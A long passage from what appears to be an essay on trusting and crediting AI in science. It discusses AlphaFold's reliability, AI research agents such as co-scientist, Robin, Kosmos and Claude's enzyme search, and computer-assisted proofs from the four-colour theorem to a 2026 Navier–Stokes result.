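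Other biologists use a prediction more like a measurement. In *Assessing Zymoseptoria tritici Candidate Effectors in the Non‐Host Nicotiana benthamiana* (October 2026), researchers studied 32 proteins from a fungus that attacks wheat. They had AlphaFold 3 produce five models of each, took the one with the highest confidence score, and searched databases for known proteins of similar shape. They had no experimental structures to correct the predicted shapes. This is reasonable for such a search, because errors of about 1 ångström matter little when comparing distantly related proteins, though they could mislead someone fitting a drug.

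In crystallography, AlphaFold provides a hypothesis, and in the wheat study it took the place of collecting and interpreting data. In both cases a person used the output, so AlphaFold meets the definition of an instrument. It is less clear that people can trust it for the same reasons they trust other instruments.

### Duede's argument

The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks they cannot. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), he accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting models made by deep learning, which trains networks with many layers and is the method behind AlphaFold. But he considers three familiar justifications for that trust and finds that none of them works. The problem arises only when scientists treat a model's output itself as knowledge. If they can check the output independently, he says, it doesn't matter that the model is epistemically opaque.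 The problem therefore applies to the wheat researchers but not to the crystallographers.

He begins with the track record. Deep learning as a whole has no usable record, because nobody knows how many failed models went unreported. A particular model has one, but developers usually measure it on data from the same source as the training data. Models that do equally well on such a test can behave very differently in use, and extreme cases may be far more common in the world than they would be under a bell curve. To predict where a model will fail, scientists would need to know what it has learned.

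AlphaFold's record is unusually good, since it includes a blind contest and thousands of later structures. But all of these are proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined. In the sample that Terwilliger and colleagues used, 86% of amino acids had confidence scores above 90, compared with 36% across human proteins. The record is therefore least informative about unsolved proteins, for which people most want predictions. The confidence score helps by marking doubtful regions, but the evidence for its reliability also comes from solved proteins.

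Duede then considers instruments that rely on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, and that electron frees others, producing a current. People may trust such a device before they can explain it, as Galileo trusted his telescope, because the same cause consistently produces the same effect. AlphaFold has no such physical connection to the protein, and someone could enter a sequence that no living thing has ever produced and still receive a shape.

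This contrast is real but less sharp than Duede makes it. Astronomers also had to trust the telescope on planets after it had been tested on ships. But this required only one assumption about light, which turned out to hold everywhere. A user of AlphaFold has to assume that what the network learned from proteins with known structures carries over to those without, which is true for only some protein families.

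Duede mostly agrees with Frigg and Reiss about instruments that rely on theory, such as simulations, because people chose the equations, know why the methods of solving them work, and could in principle do the calculations by hand. Someone could in principle do AlphaFold's calculations by hand too, but would not learn from this what principle they follow. If Duede is right, the break came with trained models, later than Humphreys placed it.

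AlphaFold contains some theory, including the triangle rule, but it learned to place hydrogen bonds without any rule for scoring them. To look inside it, Jumper and colleagues trained extra read-outs for each of the 48 rounds and obtained 192 intermediate structures for a protein. Some proteins reached their final shape within a few rounds, while a difficult one from the COVID-19 virus kept rearranging almost to the end. These structures show how a prediction develops, but they don't give biologists a general rule for when to expect a mistake.

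The last familiar ground for believing a result is trust in experts. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and reviewers approved the proof. Duede argues that this is sound only because somebody has followed the proof. AlphaFold offers no reasoning that anyone could follow. Techniques that show which parts of an input affected an output only estimate how the output would change if the input did, and people don't judge a colleague's argument by guessing how the colleague would have answered a different question. AlphaFold's confidence score is like an expert saying how sure they are without explaining why. This objection doesn't apply to models that write out a proof, since people can check the proof without knowing how the model found it.

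Duede's argument shows that the old reasons for trust don't transfer to trained models, but not that new ones must be weaker. He does not conclude that scientists should distrust the models. He expects new grounds for trust to come from studying the models by observation and experiment, much as biologists study a cell. In 2022 he thought such techniques were promising but not yet robust.

### Reliability without looking inside

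Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, believes people can establish that a program is reliable without seeing how it works. He and Nico Formanek set out this view, computational reliabilism, in 2018. Under this view, people may believe an output if the process behind it, including the scientific work around the program, is accurate most of the time. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) groups the evidence for reliability into technical performance, the scientific knowledge that went into the program, and scrutiny by the wider community. AlphaFold does well on all three, given its contest results, its use of evolution and geometry, and its testing by crystallographers who did not build it.

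Durán mentions Duede only in passing, but Durán's argument is the best reply to Duede's first step because it offers much more than the track record alone. It doesn't remove the difficulty with unsolved proteins. Ramón Alvarado also warns, in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, that good reasons for trusting a method do not automatically apply to a technology derived from it. Biologists' trust in crystallography therefore doesn't settle how far they should trust a network trained on its results.

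Durán's main opponent, Humphreys, argued in 2020 that one very serious error can destroy trust in a program even if its success rate hardly changes. For example, a face-recognition system that has always identified the right suspect might pick out an innocent person. Durán replies that people should run the program again under similar conditions. If the error disappears, it was bad luck, and they can go on trusting the program. If it recurs, the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or incomplete, and they should find out which and limit their trust accordingly. A system that fails on people wearing masks, for instance, may still be reliable for uncovered faces.

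This advice is sensible for errors that people notice, such as the failure of the Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle a larger value for horizontal speed. But a wrong shape among thousands of predictions may lead a database search to the wrong relatives, and nobody will know unless a later experiment happens to expose it.

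### When instruments learn

Indrė Žliobaitė, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, is more concerned with what sort of thing the output is than with whether to trust it. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, starts from the traditional picture of measurement, in which designers fix in advance how an instrument turns what it detects into a number and calibrate it against known standards, and scientists then interpret the number. An instrument that learns works out from examples how to turn what it detects into a number. The choice of training data, the definition of error and decisions about what is signal and what is noise all become part of the measurement, so interpretation that scientists used to do afterwards now happens during it.

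AlphaFold shows what she means. Jumper and colleagues say they trained it to produce the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure", PDB being the Protein Data Bank. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, and AlphaFold can predict their shape correctly although its input doesn't include the haem. Its output therefore describes what crystallographers would probably have deposited, which may differ from the protein's shape in a living cell. A user who doesn't know how the developers trained the network could easily miss the difference.

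Žliobaitė's second worry is that a confidence score may replace judgment instead of informing it. One number can combine noise in the data, a weakness in the model and a case unlike anything in training, and these call for different responses. Biologists already have conventions for reading pLDDT. *The mechanism for polar localization of the type IVa pilus machine* (2023) treats scores above 90 as highly accurate and advises against interpreting anything below 50. Such cut-offs are useful, but a tenth of the positions above 90 were wrong by more than 2 ångströms in the 2023 comparison. Žliobaitė compares letting a score replace judgment to the old habit of accepting a result because it passed a threshold for statistical significance.

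Instruments interpreted data before AI. The conventional trigger at CMS also interprets raw signals, but physicists wrote its rules and can argue about each one. Žliobaitė accepts that the uncertainty is of a familiar kind and that responsibility stays with people. She argues that they find this responsibility harder to exercise when toolmakers from another field settled the important assumptions before the scientist began.

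### Who answers for a prediction

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023), Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher at the same university, argues that this breaks the trust that science depends on. Modern research requires people to accept work they can't check. Koskinen distinguishes trust from mere reliance. A person who relies on a rope may be disappointed, but only someone who can take responsibility can betray trust. Scientists trust colleagues in this stronger sense, expecting them to be honest and careful, and training, peer review and good records support that trust.

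Instruments have fitted into science so far because somebody understood them. A biologist who doesn't know how a microscope works trusts the people who designed it. Scientists can't trust the developers of a trained model in the same way, because the developers don't fully know how it reaches its results either. Koskinen says that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such programs, but that a program's reliability is no substitute for a person who can answer for it.

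She considers one possible solution, treating the scientist and the program as a single extended agent. One version requires the human to be able to monitor the machine, which the machine's opacity rules out. A looser version drops this requirement, but then neither partner can take informed responsibility.

Koskinen is right that nobody can answer for AlphaFold as an engineer answers for a lens, but people can take responsibility for testing something they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and those who had studied its effects could answer for their studies. In the same way, Jumper and colleagues can answer for their tests of AlphaFold, and a biologist can answer for using a particular prediction. Heidari and Mohseni propose a similar standard, which works only if the biologist does more than look at the confidence score.

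The makers of AlphaFold also still depend on other people's experiments. Decades of laboratory work produced the structures the model learned from, and Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) argue in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that the field still needs experiments. If crystallographers stopped, the model would keep making predictions, but nobody could check the new ones against fresh structures.

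### Microscope, muse or agent

So far the model has supplied answers, and any understanding has come from people. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) consider whether machines could do more. They use a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. A program that found the best possible battery material would not provide understanding if chemists couldn't apply the idea elsewhere. Krenn and colleagues call AlphaFold an oracle for the same reason.

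They describe three roles for a computer:

- **A microscope** shows people what they can't observe. Simulations of the COVID-19 virus revealed that the sugars on its spike protein behave differently when the spike is open and when it is closed.
- **A source of inspiration** turns up something odd that people then explain. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers expected ordinary NH₃. They recognised a reaction familiar from the chemistry of acids and could then apply the idea without a computer.
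- **An agent of understanding** grasps the general idea itself and carries it over to new cases.

Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists and searched the literature, and found no example of an agent, meaning a machine that itself understands a theory. They proposed that a machine would qualify if it could either use a theory in a new context without exact computation or pass its understanding to a human expert. To test the second ability, they suggested having a person or machine teach a student a theory, then having a referee question student and teacher separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher understands the theory by their criterion.

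Language models have since made the second condition much easier to meet. They explain established theories and, unlike a textbook, answer follow-up questions. But Krenn and colleagues were looking for *new* understanding, and the strongest candidates are now in mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had found proofs of long-open problems, and specialists had studied the proofs and understood their ideas. On a generous reading of the second condition, an agent of understanding has appeared. A stricter reader could say that the specialists themselves extracted the ideas from the proofs, as the chemists did with ammonia. The evidence would be stronger if the same system had explained its idea in conversation and then applied it to a problem the specialists had not raised.

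Researchers in other sciences were more doubtful at the start of that year. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) distinguish problems with a clear goal and measure of success from those that somebody first has to formulate. AI was already good at the first kind, but experienced researchers reported that it often fell short at finding problems worth solving. Protein folding was a very well-defined problem. People had picked it out more than 50 years ago and had built both the archive and the contest for it.

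Ting and colleagues also see simulation as a precedent. Some astronomers once dismissed it as not real theory, and it gained acceptance as they learned to validate it. Ting and colleagues think AI tools may follow the same path, but they also call AI "a new kind of interlocutor", whose replies people have to interpret and can't just read off like a dial. A language model can give the reasons that Duede found missing in AlphaFold, but those may not be the reasons that produced its answer, and the model can't take responsibility for them in Koskinen's sense.

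## AI agents that propose hypotheses and interpret results, 2025 to 2026

A biologist can ask AlphaFold only one kind of question, but a language model will attempt almost any. From early 2025, developers combined language models into systems of AI agents that do several steps of research in a row. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as literature databases and code. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two of these systems, Google's co-scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. Both propose hypotheses, as the yeast robot Adam did, but unlike Adam's, their hypotheses did not have to take a form fixed in advance.

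### From a prompt to a ranked list

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini model, each with different instructions. A scientist types a research goal in ordinary language and adds any constraints, such as a limit to drugs that doctors already use. The system then works roughly like this:

1. A generation agent searches the literature and writes candidate hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among experts.
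2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a journal referee would and discards the ones with obvious faults.
3. A proximity agent works out which hypotheses resemble each other.
4. A ranking agent matches hypotheses against one another in pairs and keeps a running score for each.
5. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. Its versions join the contest as new entries, so a botched improvement can't displace the original.
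6. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and passes them to the other agents for the next round.

The scores are Elo ratings, which chess players use. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. If hypothesis A has the rating R_A and meets B with the rating R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by a constant times the difference between its actual score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and its expected score, E. With a constant of 32, a common choice in chess, a newcomer rated 1200 gains about 24 points if it beats a hypothesis rated 1400 and drops about 8 if it loses. The ranking agent tends to pair similar hypotheses, gives priority to new and high-ranking ones, and runs matches between the top-ranked hypotheses as debates over several turns.

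Google's AI co-scientist rates hypotheses much as chess players are rated, except that a language model decides who wins each match. A high rating therefore means that the model tends to prefer a hypothesis to its rivals. Google's team checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right about 78% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the ratings track correctness on questions with known answers, but much weaker evidence that they pick out the most promising new idea. Scientists can add their own reviews to the contest, which gives them a way to correct it.

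Robin needs only the name of a disease to begin. It searches the literature for processes in the body that might cause the disease, proposes a laboratory test for each, and has a language model compare the proposals in pairs. It then lists drugs to try in the winning test and ranks them the same way. After people run the experiment, an agent called Finch analyses the data, and Robin uses the analysis to propose the next round.

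### Leukaemia cells and a blinding disease

Google's researchers used co-scientist to look for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Specialists chose five drugs from its proposals, and laboratory scientists tested them on leukaemia cells grown in dishes. Three reduced the cells' survival. The best, binimetinib, already approved for melanoma, halved survival at concentrations as low as 7 nanomolar (about three millionths of a gram per litre).

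In a harder test, the researchers tried three compounds with no earlier evidence of working against this leukaemia. One of them, an experimental compound called KIRA6, halved the survival of one line of leukaemia cells at 13 nanomolar. The same effect took 517 and 817 nanomolar in two other lines.

These are good results for a first experiment, but many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish and then fail in patients, as drug companies learned from long experience with poor laboratory models. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which tries to match claims about AI research systems to the evidence for them, accepts only the narrow claim that the system generated candidates that received laboratory support "in expert-guided settings". The expert guidance matters because specialists chose which candidates on the ranked list to test, and nobody reports how a random choice from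 the list would have done.

FutureHouse tested Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows the debris that light-sensing cells shed. *Robin* (2025) reports that the system proposed treating the disease with drugs that block an enzyme called ROCK, to make this layer swallow more. One such drug did well in the first round of experiments. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on, and Finch found increased activity in a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. The strongest compound in the second round was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. It raised the cells' uptake about 7.5 times.

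It is debatable how new this was. Scientists had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease and for other retinal disorders. FutureHouse's researchers claim only to be the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on the swallowing of debris. They describe Robin's method as combining insights already in the literature, which is also how people often make discoveries. Ripasudil's effect on cells in a dish does not show whether it would save anyone's sight.

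Robin nevertheless covered more of the research process than co-scientist did. It suggested the process to target, the drugs and the follow-up experiment, and it interpreted the data, while people did the laboratory work. According to *Robin*, Finch relied heavily on prompts written by specialists to give dependable analyses, so the analyses still depended partly on the biologists' expertise.

### Answers that scientists already had

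In 2025 researchers at Imperial College London tested co-scientist, a hypothesis generator, by asking it how certain pieces of DNA pass between species of bacteria. They had spent years working this out and did not show it their unpublished results. After about two days it gave essentially the explanation they had reached, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* ("AI's part in research is changing profoundly"). Tiago Costa, one of the microbiologists, compared discovery to a 100-metre race in which scientists with such an assistant might start at the 30-metre mark.

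The comparison is fair if one remembers how much the system had to start from. José Penadés, who worked on the project with Costa, told *New Scientist* in 2025 that all the pieces had already been published in scattered places and that the system had put them together. Years of experiments had produced those pieces, and the Imperial group had also worked out that the question was worth asking and how to state it. The test shows that co-scientist can assemble a correct hypothesis, but not that it would have found the problem itself.

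The company Dewpoint Therapeutics studies condensates, droplets of protein and other molecules inside cells, and was looking for ways to dissolve them. Co-scientist instead proposed gluing the droplets together with a chemical reaction, which might stop the cell from reading MYC, a gene that drives many cancers. Zhang reports that the researchers found the idea attractive and that their laboratory had never considered it. The idea still has to work, but scientists would welcome a colleague's proposal that challenged their plan in this way.

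### The column that Kosmos missed

Kosmos was built by Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad aim, and its agents then alternate between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. They keep a shared record of their findings, which later agents use to decide what to do next. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues report that the agents read about 1,500 papers and execute about 42,000 lines of code in a typical run. Collaborating scientists estimated that a long run did the equivalent of six months of their own research.

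Mitchener and colleagues also had independent scientists check 102 statements from Kosmos reports, and 79% were accurate. About 86% of the statements based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82% of those from the literature, but only 58% of those that combined results into a broader interpretation.

Zhang reports that Kosmos made a different kind of mistake when Philine Guckelberger, a molecular geneticist at Stanford University, gave it a dataset with 30 million rows. At first the system ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After a scientist pointed this out, it found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells.

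Kosmos found something new in data that people already had, which might have taken a person months, but it needed someone who knew what one column of the data was for. Unlike Adam, whose errors came from gaps in what people had given it, Kosmos had the information but did not use it, so inspecting its inputs would not have revealed the fault. A scientist who knew the dataset less well might have accepted Kosmos's first answer, which gives laboratories a practical reason to keep people who know their data closely.

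### The enzyme with repeats

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model, Claude, had discovered an enzyme system. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic says it formed a life sciences group that spring to see whether general AI models could speed up such discoveries. The group's agents search DNA databases for unfamiliar families of proteins and propose hypotheses about them. People test these hypotheses in the laboratory, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists".

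About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching more than 200,000 sequences in a study of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*). They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20 for further study (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*). One agent noticed "by eye" that stretches of DNA near one of the enzymes repeated (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The DNA came from viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, and its scientists studied it further in the laboratory.

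The comparison with CRISPR, the basis of today's gene editing, attracted most of the attention. Biologists first noticed CRISPR in the 1980s as an odd set of repeats in bacterial DNA. They took about 20 years to show that the repeats were part of a defence against viruses, and several more to turn that defence into a tool. In early October, ART's function was still unknown, as CRISPR's was in the 1980s.

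Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that a team there had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published the work but had discussed it with Claude, which it used regularly. Mestre told the New York Times that the open question was whether the AI had reached its result by its own reasoning or with help from what the team had told it. He also worried that such conversations might be used to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude had not learned from users' conversations, and that the company's biologists had no access to them. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which The Irish Times also carried, reports the exchange.

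By October Mestre was expressing the suspicion more cautiously. *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, CNN, 2026) reports that Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

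Mestre says a person at Anthropic may have pointed the agents at a promising part of the database, in which case a human made the most important decision. Anthropic says people named a broad family of enzymes and the agents decided what in it was odd. The announcement alone isn't enough to tell which account is right. It would help to know what instructions people gave the agents, and how often agents with vaguer instructions find the same repeats.

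Galileo worried that rivals would copy his lenses, but nobody feared that a telescope would pass on what its owner had seen. The Copenhagen team, however, had described unpublished work to Claude before Anthropic opened a laboratory in the same field. Nothing in the public record contradicts Anthropic's denial, but even if it is entirely correct, a scientist in that position has to rely on the company's word. Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

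### Tool or discoverer

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. In *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review traces part of the anger to how AI companies present their products. The companies insist that their systems make the discoveries, rather than offering them as tools for scientists, as the makers of microscopes and supercomputers do. But new knowledge usually comes from many people working together with a growing stock of tools.

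O'Donnell accepts that narrowing a huge database to a few leads is valuable and asks for clearer standards on what counts as a discovery. The seven steps of research provide one such standard. The agents proposed that the repeats and the enzyme belong together. They also did part of the work of collecting and interpreting data, by searching a database that others had filled. People chose the broad question and ran the laboratory tests. The interpretation was unfinished because nobody knew what the system was for, and practical use was even further off.

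By that standard, the critics are right that "discovered a novel enzyme system" was a stronger claim than the evidence supported. But the comparison with microscopes understates what the agents contributed. A biologist using a microscope decides what looks strange, whereas here an agent picked it out. Astronomers who noticed something unexpected on a photographic plate have received credit for it, even when others explained it later.

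### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Google's tournament and Anthropic's search both depend on a machine deciding which ideas deserve more work. Researchers call this ability research taste, and several groups set out to measure it in 2026. In August, for example, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton published *TASTE* on an Anthropic research blog. *TASTE* tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

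A tournament can work even with an unreliable judge if the judge's errors are random. If a model judged each pair correctly only 60% of the time, the majority verdict of 25 independent judgments would still be right about 85% of the time. But a model that prefers the wrong proposal for something like its fluent style will probably prefer it again in the next match. Drug screeners had the same problem with compounds that glow by themselves, and solved it with a second assay. For co-scientist, a human reviewer or an experiment provides the second check.

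*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they produced with papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. As a group, the models cited as widely as the researchers and took up the same tasks and methods, but they rarely proposed the specific approaches that the researchers pursued.

This test could penalise originality, because it counts a brilliant idea that no human had as a miss. To check, the researchers had experts compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that most were weak ideas and few were missed opportunities. The experts may share their community's blind spots, and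 their ratings are predictions, but both methods support the same conclusion.

### The division of the work

The cases divide the steps as follows.

| Case | Who chose the question | Who proposed the hypothesis | Who ran the test | Who interpreted the data | Who judged the result important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-scientist, leukaemia | Google's researchers | Co-scientist | Laboratory scientists | Scientists | The system ranked the ideas, and specialists chose among them |
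| Robin, dry macular degeneration | FutureHouse chose the disease, Robin the process to target | Robin | Laboratory scientists | Finch, with specialists' prompts | Robin ranked the drugs, and people decided to publish |
| Kosmos, cancer-cell data | Scientists at Stanford | Kosmos | Nobody ran a new one, since the data existed | Kosmos, after a scientist's correction | Scientists |
| Claude, ART | Anthropic's scientists, in outline | Claude agents | Anthropic's scientists | Agents found the pattern, and its function remained unknown | Agents chose 20 candidates, Anthropic announced one, and other biologists disagreed |

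Adam had already performed the middle steps, but only for one form of hypothesis in one organism. Removing that restriction made a large practical difference, because Adam's makers had to build a model of yeast before the system could start, whereas a user of co-scientist only has to write a paragraph.

Test design has changed in a similar way. Adam and the drug-screening robot Eve chose from experiments that people had formatted for them, while newer agents write out the procedure. In July 2026 researchers asked Biomni, a system from the company Phylo, to plan the insertion of a short piece of DNA into a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Biomni chose the sequence and planned the assembly, the bacterial growth and a check that the insertion had worked. Ross King, who built Adam, told Zhang that such plans look complete but are often unreliable, like a soufflé recipe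 in the hands of someone who has never baked. The person doing the experiment still has to notice when something goes wrong.

The clearest novelty is that these agents judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing. Earlier machines such as the CMS trigger and Eve also selected, but each applied numerical criteria to items of a single kind, and people had set up the criteria or the training behind them. Co-scientist compares two ideas in words and decides which is better, with no formula for merit. The Claude agents cut 3,500 candidates to 20, and one of them treated a set of repeats as worth attention. No machine before the language models made such judgments across fields. The agents did only part of the judging, since people decided which leads to test and what to announce, and *IdeaTaste* gives some reason to doubt how well the machines do it.

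Robin's choice of a target shows that people and an AI system can also share the first step, choosing the question. FutureHouse asked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, and Robin decided to target the clearing of debris. In many laboratories, choosing that narrower question is most of what a senior scientist does. People set the overall question in every case above, but the more broadly they state it, the more they leave the system to choose.

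Experiments also limit what AI agents can do. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that a program can check a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of them and keep those that work, while a biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Zitnik writes that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal in biomedicine, and proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps track of what each result means for each hypothesis.

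The division of labour between people and machines has partly reversed. In a screening laboratory of the 1990s, robots handled the samples and people decided what the results meant, whereas in Anthropic's laboratory agents suggest what to look at and people do the handling. LabOS, built by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, goes further. Its AI agents watch the experimenter's work through smart glasses, offer guidance and raise an alarm when something departs from the plan, though the experimenter remains in control. These systems still depend on people, but increasingly to do the physical work and give permission to continue. For example, the repeats would have remained a pattern in a database if the staff of Anthropic's laboratory had declined to test ART.

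## Proof by computer, from the four-colour theorem to 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so an automated proof does not have to wait for anyone to run an experiment. If someone has written out the proof in full logical detail, a simple program can check it. When a machine finds such a proof, people can agree that the theorem is true and still disagree about whether finding it that way was useful. They first had this argument in the 1970s, over the four-colour theorem.

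### Four colours

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, while colouring a map of the counties of England, noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. The four-colour theorem extends this to every map on a flat sheet, where regions count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, not just a corner. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later. But most of Kempe's method was sound, and the eventual proof grew out of it.

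Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. We can assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner. If each country's score is 6 minus the number of its neighbours, the scores add up to 12. (A map shaped like a dodecahedron has 12 countries with five neighbours each, so each country scores 1.) Since the total is positive, some country must have five neighbours or fewer.

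If a country has three neighbours, you can remove it, colour the remaining map with four colours, and give the country a colour its neighbours don't use. If it has four neighbours, they might be red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. Kempe followed the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it frees red for the missing country. If it does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chain that starts at the green neighbour frees green instead. Kempe made his mistake in the case of five neighbours.

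Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois replaced that one troublesome case with a long list of larger groups of countries, called configurations. They had to show that every map contains at least one of these configurations and that none of them can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours.

For the first part, they moved the scores between neighbouring countries according to more than 300 rules. This leaves the total at 12, so some country always ends up above zero, and they worked out every arrangement of neighbours that could allow this. They did most of this work by hand, over hundreds of pages, and their children helped check it.

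A computer did the second part. For each configuration, it went through every way of colouring the surrounding ring of countries and had to show that each colouring either extended to the countries inside or could be changed by Kempe's swaps into one that did. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings, and there were 1,834 configurations, which Appel and Haken later cut to 1,482. The calculation took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and they announced the proof in the summer of 1976.

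### Tymoczko's objection

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko stated the unease most fully in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He thought that a proof should convince people, that a mathematician should be able to survey it from start to finish, and that logicians should be able to write it out in a formal language. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. People believed it because of a computer's output, much as they believe the result of an experiment. He concluded that mathematicians would have to either give up the theorem or change their idea of proof.

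Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trusted a genius called Simon so completely that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in their papers. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form. People have better reasons for trusting the computer, but those reasons concern circuits and programs rather than the maps in the four-colour theorem.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof, so a computer only extends their means of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that mathematicians already rely on this kind of experience whenever they trust a long hand calculation, because they assume that whoever did it made no mistakes. These replies deal well with the question of certainty, but they don't explain why so many mathematicians still felt that something was missing.

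The handwritten part of the proof, which people had checked, turned out to be weaker than the computer part. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Germany, found an error in the handwritten part in 1981, and Appel and Haken published a corrected version of the proof as a book in 1989. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof, gave up, and produced their own, which used 633 configurations and 32 rules and still needed a computer.

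Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in 2005 using Coq, a program that checks every logical step. It covered the reasoning about maps and also proved that the programs for checking the 633 configurations were correct. A reader now had to trust only Coq's small core and agree that Gonthier had stated the theorem correctly. The proof met Tymoczko's demand for a formal proof but not for one that a person could survey.

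### What Thurston thought people wanted

The alarm over the 1976 proof had faded long before Gonthier finished. Proofs of this kind stayed rare, few other theorems depended on the result, and people could follow the strategy but not the cases. Appel and Haken had designed the strategy themselves, and a lecturer could teach it in an afternoon.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston thought the controversy over the computer proof reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that Thurston started by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems.

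Thurston illustrated this from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Some advised their students to avoid it because he was using up its open problems. Thurston did not think he had exhausted the subject, but he had produced answers faster than he had explained how to think about them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching other people his methods.

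### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, internal friction, its own motion and any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included them in its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The institute asked whether a fluid flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Under the official problem statement, a solver may include a smooth outside force.

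On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, with such a force, a fluid can blow up. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI published a paper and a formal proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker like Coq.

Five days earlier Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had warned about something like this. Engineers and weather forecasters know from experience what their fluid simulations can and can't do, so a proof either way would change little in practice. The problem was valuable because work on it produced new ideas, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it as a source of further advances.

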